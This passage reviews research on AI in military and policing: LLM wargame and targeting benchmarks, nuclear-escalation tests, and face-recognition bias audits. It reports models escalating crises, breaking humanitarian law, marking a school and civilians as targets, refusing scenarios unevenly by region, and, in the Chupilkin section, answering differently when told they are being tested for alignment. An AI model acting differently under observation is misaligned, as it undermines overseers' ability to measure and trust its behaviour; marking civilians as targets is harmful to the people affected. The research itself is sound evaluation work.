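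Language models learn shortcuts too, and the form of a question can affect the answer when only its meaning should. The models that learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian are a mild example. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which formatting changes that preserved a question's meaning caused large swings in accuracy. In others, models favoured certain positions in a list, so reordering multiple-choice options changed the answer. The position of "attack" in a list of options is as irrelevant as the grass under a tank. Wording also varies more than grass does, since two staff officers will rarely phrase a request identically.

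Language models are also harder to score than image classifiers, because experts disagree about the right response to a border crisis but not about whether a photograph shows a tank. Researchers therefore either grade answers against a checklist written by experts or measure how much the answers change when they should stay the same.

### Missing and contradictory reports

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the checklist method in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and in each scenario the model commands one limited engagement. They replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions, and discarded any scenario that a model appeared to remember from its training text.

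The team tested nine models in January and February 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were commercial models that ran in their developers' data centres. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick were large models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.5-4B and two models from 2024, Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B, were small enough to run on a laptop.

Each plan earned up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. Li and colleagues converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84, the highest of the nine models. All of them did worse in cities than in open country. Claude's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.80 and DeepSeek's from 0.85 to 0.64. Li and colleagues attribute this to the civilians, protected buildings and blocked lines of sight that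 a plan for a city must account for.

To imitate the confusion of battle, they then deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario. Claude's score fell slowly at first, to 0.82 and then 0.74, but dropped to 0.52 once 60 per cent of the text was missing. When more than 40 per cent was missing, the models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for the missing facts. If a scenario had lost its details of terrain and nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers.

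Contradictory reports hurt performance more than missing information did. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting claims from apparently credible sources, Claude scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same share was missing. The two versions contained roughly the same amount of true information, so the false reports probably account for much of the gap. Models tended to pick one account and follow it without weighing the sources. An enemy could exploit this by planting a few plausible reports.

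A human commander would also plan worse with most of the briefing missing, so not all of the decline is brittleness. Li and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. The checklist also gave no points for asking for more information, so a sensible reply could have scored badly.

A further weakness is that GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the answers, including their own. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the experts' legal checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent without the checklists. Bias towards a judge's own style could still have inflated some models' scores, though it would not easily explain why one model's score fell as information disappeared.

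### Legal violations and small models

Li and colleagues also counted how often a plan broke international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions. The violation rates below cover only the points at which the law limited what a commander could do.

| Model | Violations | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
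| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 65.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The commercial models mostly erred in difficult cases, such as judging how much harm to civilians a military gain could justify. The small models often ordered direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. Across the nine models, those that named the relevant legal limits more often broke them less often, which suggests that many violations began with a failure to identify the limit.

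A high refusal rate is not a reliable sign of good legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6, but its answers violated the law more often. Refusals also varied by region. The commercial models refused all the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though the country names had been removed, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable.

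Small models matter to armies because a drone or forward post may have no link to a data centre. Engineers can shrink these models further by quantisation, which stores their internal numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. In tests by Li and colleagues, quantisation cut Llama-3.2-3B's decision score from 0.17 to 0.10 and raised its violation rate from 69 to 92.5 per cent. The compressed models were still slow, taking 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision and meeting a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. The researchers compressed only the small models, which already planned badly, so the result is weak evidence of how compression would affect a capable model.

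Five of the models had a reasoning mode, in which they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Turning it on raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and barely changed decision quality. Li and colleagues suggest a version that takes less compute, in which the model is instructed to list three legal constraints before recommending anything, but they did not report a separate test of it.

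### Escalation and repeated runs

Concern that language models escalate crises goes back to wargames published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the best known, in which Rivera and colleagues had the same model play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. They ran the game with GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All five escalated at first, with no predictable pattern, and the worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings. In another 2024 game, between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since replaced all the models in Rivera's game several times.

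The concern persists with newer models. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations in which frontier models led opposing nuclear states. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, according to Jensen and colleagues, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such models already shape the discussions of human strategists.

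A dramatic result in one game could be due to chance, so Jensen and colleagues measured how often models make the same choice when given the same prompt again. The team came from the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells language-model software to the Pentagon. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a state can hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Varying the state and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order. The models, released between April 2025 and February 2026, were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

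The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and the figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A tester who runs each prompt once can easily miss this inconsistency. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, five runs will contain no such recommendation about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

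Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Wording had a smaller effect than one might expect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Some change may be reasonable, because a threat to survival is a relevant fact. Disagreement between identical runs is harder to justify, because nothing about the crisis has changed.

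### How announcing a test changes the answers

A model can also answer differently because the prompt mentions a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models ranged from Llama 4 Maverick and Command A (2025) to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Each scenario described five facts as either low or high, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

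Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. The largest drop was in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The extra sentence also changed which facts mattered. The table shows the effect of changing each fact from low to high, measured in standard deviations of a model's scores so that the general fall in scores does not distort the comparison. Higher success and support raised willingness to go to war, while higher values of the other three facts lowered it.

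| Fact | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that announced a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The small rise for civilian victims was not statistically significant. The models mainly gave less weight to the reasons for going to war, so a tester who looked only at the lower scores could wrongly conclude that the models were giving more weight to civilians.

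A routine test of a vehicle detector can mislead because it repeats the conditions of training. A language model may behave differently when told that it is being tested, so an agency that discloses the test may measure behaviour that it will not see in use. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The experiment used one unusually blunt sentence to signal a test, and it did not show whether subtler signs have the same effect.

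### Differences between countries and regions

Country names can change a model's advice. In a 2025 foreign-policy benchmark, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and varied which country the model advised. According to Elbaum and Panter, the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. The models also differed greatly. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both were released in 2024.

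The order of states was different in the nuclear benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine states. The two results are compatible because the earlier benchmark used older models and covered many kinds of intervention. A model could often choose to send American troops abroad but seldom choose to make American nuclear threats.

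Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. Pakistan's real policy includes threats of early nuclear use, and a quarter of the sampled answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If bias means systematic error, a tester must know the right answer to call a difference biased, and nobody knows it here. Other results they review are harder to justify on strategic grounds. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language of a staff paper should not affect whether a state uses nuclear weapons.

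*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether the location of a war affects which targets a model selects. In each game, one model played all six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. The scenario was identical except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall ran ten games per region with each of GPT-4o (2024), LLaMA-3.1 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025).

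The choice of model mattered most. LLaMA attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Drinkall assigned a number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These death counts are useful for comparison but do not predict real casualties.

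Region had no statistically significant effect on strikes against civilian targets. If region made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 76 per cent of the time. But a test with ten games per region can easily miss a moderate bias, so the result does not show that the models treat regions equally.

Some regional differences appeared in strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Gemini struck 1.8 times as many of them in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.6 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA struck about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. Differences were easier to detect in dual-use strikes than in civilian ones because each model averaged around 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per game but only one to three civilian strikes.

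### The Vals tests and the school in Minab

The most recent study, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, used pictures and appeared on 17 November 2026. The San Francisco company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). They included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were current that autumn.

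One set of tests used computer-generated drone images of a battlefield like those in Ukraine, with civilians present. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, on plain requests for military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one object in 71 per cent of responses and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 per cent. These percentages measure how often the models marked something, not how often they made mistakes. Opus 5.5 mistakenly drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

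Another test used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026. The photographs were from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall separating the two sites. Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in 22 of the standard trials, while OpenAI's models never did.

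If the 32 trials were independent, a result of 22 would be compatible with a true rate between about 50 and 80 per cent, and a result of zero with a rate as high as 9 per cent. The gap between the two companies' models is still far too large to be chance. But refusals depended on how the researchers framed the request, and under another framing three OpenAI models selected the school 9, 11 and 13 times. Their results of zero in the standard trials therefore don't show that they could reliably recognise a school.

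The test also doesn't show why a model marked the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Vals counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. A model might have mistaken the school for part of the compound, treated the compound as a cue that everything nearby was military, or drawn its box imprecisely. Researchers could test the second explanation by hiding the compound and rerunning the test, as radar researchers did when they hid the vehicle or the ground.

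Some newer versions were less cautious than earlier ones. On the satellite pictures, according to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 picked out at least one target in 6 per cent of its answers, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 per cent. Vals links the change in Claude to the constitution (a document that describes how Claude should behave) that Anthropic published in January 2026, but the timing alone does not establish the cause. For buyers, this means that a test of one version may not hold for the next.

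Anthropic called the results unacceptable. A spokesperson said the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that new safeguards were already in development. The spokesperson also said that the tests assessed image recognition rather than any real military operation, and that today's leading systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break its policies, and is building further protection against misuse involving drones. Google said it did not design its models for these purposes and bars their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

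Vals thinks general-purpose models can't easily be used for real-time targeting because they are too slow and a drone's computers are too limited. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the company sees a more immediate danger in using these models to label large amounts of battle footage as training data for other systems. A narrow detector trained on such labels could learn to treat ambulances as targets.

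### Reducing escalation with settings and instructions

Users can change some of this behaviour. Elbaum and Panter repeated the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024 with little safety training, and adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature T, the probability of an option with score s is proportional to e^(s/T). For example, a model that chose the more violent of two options 10 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose it about 1.2 per cent of the time at 0.5.

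At a temperature of 1, the game's average escalation score was 6.37. It fell to 3.96 at 0.5 and to 3.33 at 0.01, and the results varied less. The instructions in the prompt had an even larger effect. When Elbaum and Panter told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before each move, the score fell by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and nuclear strikes disappeared. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

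That conclusion goes further than one small model can support, although Elbaum and Panter argue that better-trained models should be easier to control. A low temperature also helps only when the model's most likely answer is a good one. If a model chooses the violent option 60 per cent of the time, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to 69 per cent. The calmer game is also unsurprising because the model was instructed to de-escalate. The study did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so a state that always backed down would score well.

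The experiment shows that the level of escalation measured depends on a model's settings and instructions as well as on the model itself. An agency can use those settings and instructions to reduce escalation, but a few careless words in a prompt might also increase it.

### Public models and fielded systems

Critics can fairly object that these tests use public models in invented scenarios, not the systems that armed forces use. Vals did not have access to the versions that companies adapt for government, and its test left out legal checks, human oversight and the military's own targeting procedures. The nuclear benchmark offered only fixed choices. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a sample of the crisis prompts, the models did so 19 per cent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that such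 tests reveal little about what happens when people use a model under time pressure in a military hierarchy.

Tests designed to find failures can also give a one-sided picture. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reported that on some military and intelligence tasks, models could do work that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. A model may be very good at finding people from scattered clues and still mark a school as a target.

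Public and military models differ less for office work than for weapons. The Pentagon's chatbot portal launched with a version of Google's Gemini, which may well behave like the public model. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes how a user asked the chatbot about a commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors of a strike on a boat. The chatbot replied that the order was clearly illegal, and a military source got a similar answer to a similar question. However, the user had asked directly about the rules, whereas the models in WARBENCH had to notice a legal limit while planning an attack.

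Testing the complete system, with its own instructions, documents and users, would answer the objection better than more testing of public models. Jensen and colleagues recommend such testing and have published their scenarios and prompts, so an agency could run them on its own system and compare the results with those for the public models.

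## Audits of bias in identification and targeting

### How a bias audit works

Language models give more aggressive advice to some countries than to others, but it is hard to call this bias when nobody knows what the right advice is. Face recognition is easier to audit because there is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person.

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the user sets. An auditor fixes the threshold and runs two kinds of search. In the first, the database contains a photograph of the person, and a search that fails to return it is a miss. In the second, the person is not in the database, so any match is a false positive. The auditor then calculates both error rates for each group and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

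A higher match threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses, so an audit result means little unless the threshold is reported. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a dispute over the threshold used to test Amazon's Rekognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union ran the software at its default threshold of 80 per cent, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. A disproportionate number of those members were people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 per cent for police work, and that the choice of mugshots might have skewed the result.

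### NIST's findings since 2019

NIST published the first large audit in 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The main result was that groups differed much more in false positives than in misses. Many but not all of the algorithms showed such differences. According to a summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

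NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches and false positives to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Dim lighting hides the features of dark-skinned people, bright lighting washes out those of fair-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height views very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, because the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups. One possible reason is that its training data contained too few faces from those groups.

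Accuracy has improved since then. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025, the software's error rate fell by a factor of three for comparing two good portraits and by a factor of five for searching a large collection of mugshots.

The gap between groups has not closed in the same way. NIST's demographic table, last updated in March 2025, shows how often each algorithm mistakes two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth for one person. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, this false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. For the most accurate algorithm, it was about 17 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35–50 to about one in 50 for West African women over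 65.

The ratio between two groups' error rates can stay the same while the harm from errors shrinks. If the rates fall from 2 and 4 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent, the second group's rate is still twice the first's, but the difference has halved from 2 percentage points to 1. That remaining difference may hardly matter for unlocking phones. It matters more in police work, where photographs are worse and errors are more common. A more accurate system can also produce more errors in total if agencies use it more.

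Some companies have reduced the ratio as well. The federation examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the gaps by region, sex and age, SenseTime's gaps had widened, and the other four had mixed records. The improvements suggest that developers can reduce bias.

NIST's largest ratios are uncertain because there are fewer photographs of narrow groups, such as West African women over 65. Countries may also differ in their cameras, or in how often officials attach the wrong name to a photograph. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that in practice the company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups.

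### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, and they run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They submit an image from a source such as CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this Cognitec software on 401 volunteers. The researchers mixed the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 custody images, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At thresholds of 0.80 or lower, false match rates differed widely between groups in searches for people who were not in the database. The last four columns of the table show these rates.

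| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 it was less than five times as high, but the difference grew from about 10 to 57 percentage points. The ratio at 0.80 is imprecise because the test included only 82 white women, and 0.1 per cent of their roughly 800 searches is about one false match. The overall gap between white people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance.

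Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed 13 per cent of the Black people, 9 per cent of the white people and 2 per cent of the Asian people who were in the database. An agency could equalise false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but matches would still not be equally reliable if the groups had different base rates.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs' national council raised the threshold for a possible match. The share of searches that produced one then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the council soon reversed the change. The lost matches would have included both false leads and real suspects, but the percentages don't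 show how many of each.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gap in false positives was large. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

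In November 2025 the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review these searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. HMICFRS's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, adds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to.

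### A better algorithm and its limits

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. Grother, who leads NIST's face recognition tests, lists reliance on old algorithms as a risk.

The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm as the replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it made no errors for any group on the same photographs when the threshold was between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a much higher threshold, chosen so that the algorithm found 95 per cent of people overall, it found 95.3 per cent of Black men but only 90.2 per cent of Black women. Whether the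 new software shows measurable bias therefore depends on the threshold.

The perfect result also depends on good photographs. The volunteers faced the camera in most of them, and the researchers retook many of the blurred ones. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the range of scores, so police may need a different threshold for CCTV stills, which may produce errors at every threshold. Zero false positives in about 3,900 searches is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.1 per cent, or more if false positives tend to cluster in searches for the same volunteer.

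### Image quality, database size and who bears the error

Poor photographs increase both false matches and missed matches. One leading algorithm missed about one match in 500 when it compared mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa portraits. Surveillance images are even harder to match. The Federation of American Scientists found some evidence that the gap between groups grows as the task gets harder, but no large collection of surveillance images records the people's identities and groups. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. In one case, police jailed Christopher Gatlin for 17 months after a search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

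Larger databases create more chances for a false match. If the software wrongly matches a share f of all pairs, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N people is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose f is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another, and each person is searched against people of their own group. With 10,000 people in the database, the chances of at least one false match are 1 and 9.5 per cent. With 100,000, they are 9.5 and 63 per cent. The larger database lowers the ratio between the groups but widens the difference from about 9 to 54 percentage points. NIST notes that some search algorithms do not work through the database pair by pair, so this formula does not fit them and testers have to measure their searches directly.

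The British police database is about 100 times as large as the one used in the laboratory test, so it would probably produce more false positives at the same threshold. Its demographic make-up also matters, because a false match usually comes from the same group as the person in the search photograph. If the police database contains relatively few Black women, a search for a Black woman has fewer similar faces to match by mistake.

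A false match in a search of this kind harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV image. When an officer photographs a person in the street and searches for their face, a false match harms the person photographed, because the officer may question them further.

The choice of whom to search for also affects who comes under suspicion. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.70, if the search photographs had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women would make up 9 per cent of these false matches, compared with about 1 per cent of arrests. Asian men would make up 27 per cent, compared with 7 per cent of arrests, and white men 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent. If each group were searched for equally often, Black women's share would be 37 per cent. The laboratory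 concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the bias of the algorithm.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE agents had a phone app called Mobile Fortify for this purpose. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead to an American citizen being wrongfully detained or deported. A missed match could also cause harm if an agent takes the absence of a record as a sign that someone is in the country illegally.

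NIST's demographic tests use formal portraits and airport photographs, so their figures are a poor guide to how often ICE's searches in the field produce false matches. The figures still give a reason to check, because false matches were more common for people born in West Africa, South Asia and East Asia than for Eastern Europeans, and immigration officers are likely to search for many people from those regions. An audit of ICE's searches would need to use photographs that its agents took in the field and report error rates by region of birth.

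Border rules also influence whose faces the government holds. Citizens entering the country can decline face recognition, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years. If officers search such a collection, most of the people at risk of being falsely matched to someone else will be non-citizens.

### How bias enters military systems

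No comparable audit of a military target recogniser or targeting aid appears to be public. The fullest account is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025. It draws on the research literature, interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It therefore describes plausible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

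Bias can enter through the data. Developers may treat the male body as the standard when they estimate what a weapon does to people, and so misjudge the harm to children or pregnant women. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that learns to recognise protected buildings from examples of Western churches and misses places of worship elsewhere. Accurate records can also introduce bias if an army has watched one district more closely than others, as with the smuggling searches described earlier. SIPRI recommends data from the place where the system will be used, but notes that collecting it may require more surveillance of people there.

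Design choices introduce bias through proxies, measurable signs that stand in for something a system cannot observe. A developer might use phone activity to estimate how many civilians are in an area, which would undercount people who cannot afford a phone. Experts at the workshop considered a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) that holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head. Such a weapon could kill people who surrender with a different gesture. A system designed to detect threatening behaviour could wrongly flag a person with a disability who shouts or does not respond to a command.

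A system that was accurate at first can become biased through use. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during a conflict, so a prewar model of the population becomes less accurate for people with disabilities, who find it hardest to flee. Systems that keep learning from their users can also absorb an individual analyst's preferences.

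### From a label to a strike recommendation

A target profile is a set of characteristics that a military treats as signs of a lawful target. Blanchard and Bruun note that some forces treated men of a certain age in certain places as fighters before they used AI. A learned system could turn that assumption into a recommendation, as in the following invented example.

Analysts label old drone footage, marking groups of armed young men as "enemy" because the fighters wear no uniforms. A developer trains a system on these labels. The system cannot observe whether someone belongs to an armed group, so it learns to use apparent sex and age, the presence of a rifle and movement in a group. In use, it gives a high score to some men who are hunting, and the decision-support software puts them near the top of a list of proposed targets. An officer sees the score and a short clip that does show armed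 men, which seems to confirm the score.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Suppose a district has 10,000 men of fighting age, of whom 200 are fighters, and the system flags 160 of the fighters and 490 of the other men. About a quarter of its flags are correct. But if the testers use the same rule as the analysts and label all 650 flagged men as enemies, they will report a precision of 100 per cent. A face recognition auditor avoids this error by testing on volunteers whose identities are known. A military auditor would need independent evidence of who the men were, which is often unavailable.

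The error affects three duties under international humanitarian law. One of these, the duty of distinction, requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objects. Lawyers disagree about how specific a profile must be. Some argue that the law requires a judgement about each person in context, while others think it gives forces broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that this discretion would not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors.

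The duty of proportionality forbids attacks that are likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. If the software counts the hunters as fighters, it makes the strike look more acceptable both by leaving them out of its estimate of civilian harm and by adding them to the expected military advantage. A commander's decision is legally judged by what was reasonably foreseeable at the time, so the judgment depends heavily on whether the commander should have known about the bias.

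The duty of precaution requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target. SIPRI argues that an officer who accepts a flawed recommendation without further checks breaches this duty, and that negligence can be enough for a breach even if the officer did not intend to harm civilians. A separate rule prohibits adverse distinction, meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. This rule clearly protects prisoners, but states have not settled whether it applies to the choice of targets.

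### Bias against one's own side

Bias can also endanger a military's own allies. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical case in which coalition troops drive a Soviet-designed T-72 tank. An AI system classifies the tank as hostile with 89 per cent confidence because every T-72 in its training data belonged to an enemy. The mechanism resembles what Shaya observed in radar images, where networks mistook unfamiliar views of a vehicle for another type that was better covered in the training data.

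The fault lies partly in the labels. A recogniser may correctly identify a T-72, but the type of tank does not show which side is using it. If the developer's labels treat "T-72" and "hostile" as the same category, more pictures of T-72s will not help unless some show tanks with allied crews. Even then, allied and hostile tanks may look identical, in which case the system will need other information, such as radio identification or the reported positions of friendly units.

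An auditor can test for this by grouping the test vehicles by owner as well as type, then counting how often the system marks each ally's vehicles as hostile. Ruzic recommends including non-NATO partners and captured equipment in the tests, and giving the testers authority to block a system that fails. This may be the easiest military bias to measure, because a coalition can establish who owns allied vehicles but not who the men in old drone footage were.

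### The Pentagon's bias bounties

The Pentagon has asked outsiders to search for bias in AI systems. In early 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a bias bounty, a competition that paid members of the public for finding biased behaviour in a chatbot. In a later exercise, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible medical uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The office announced in January 2025 that the testers had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

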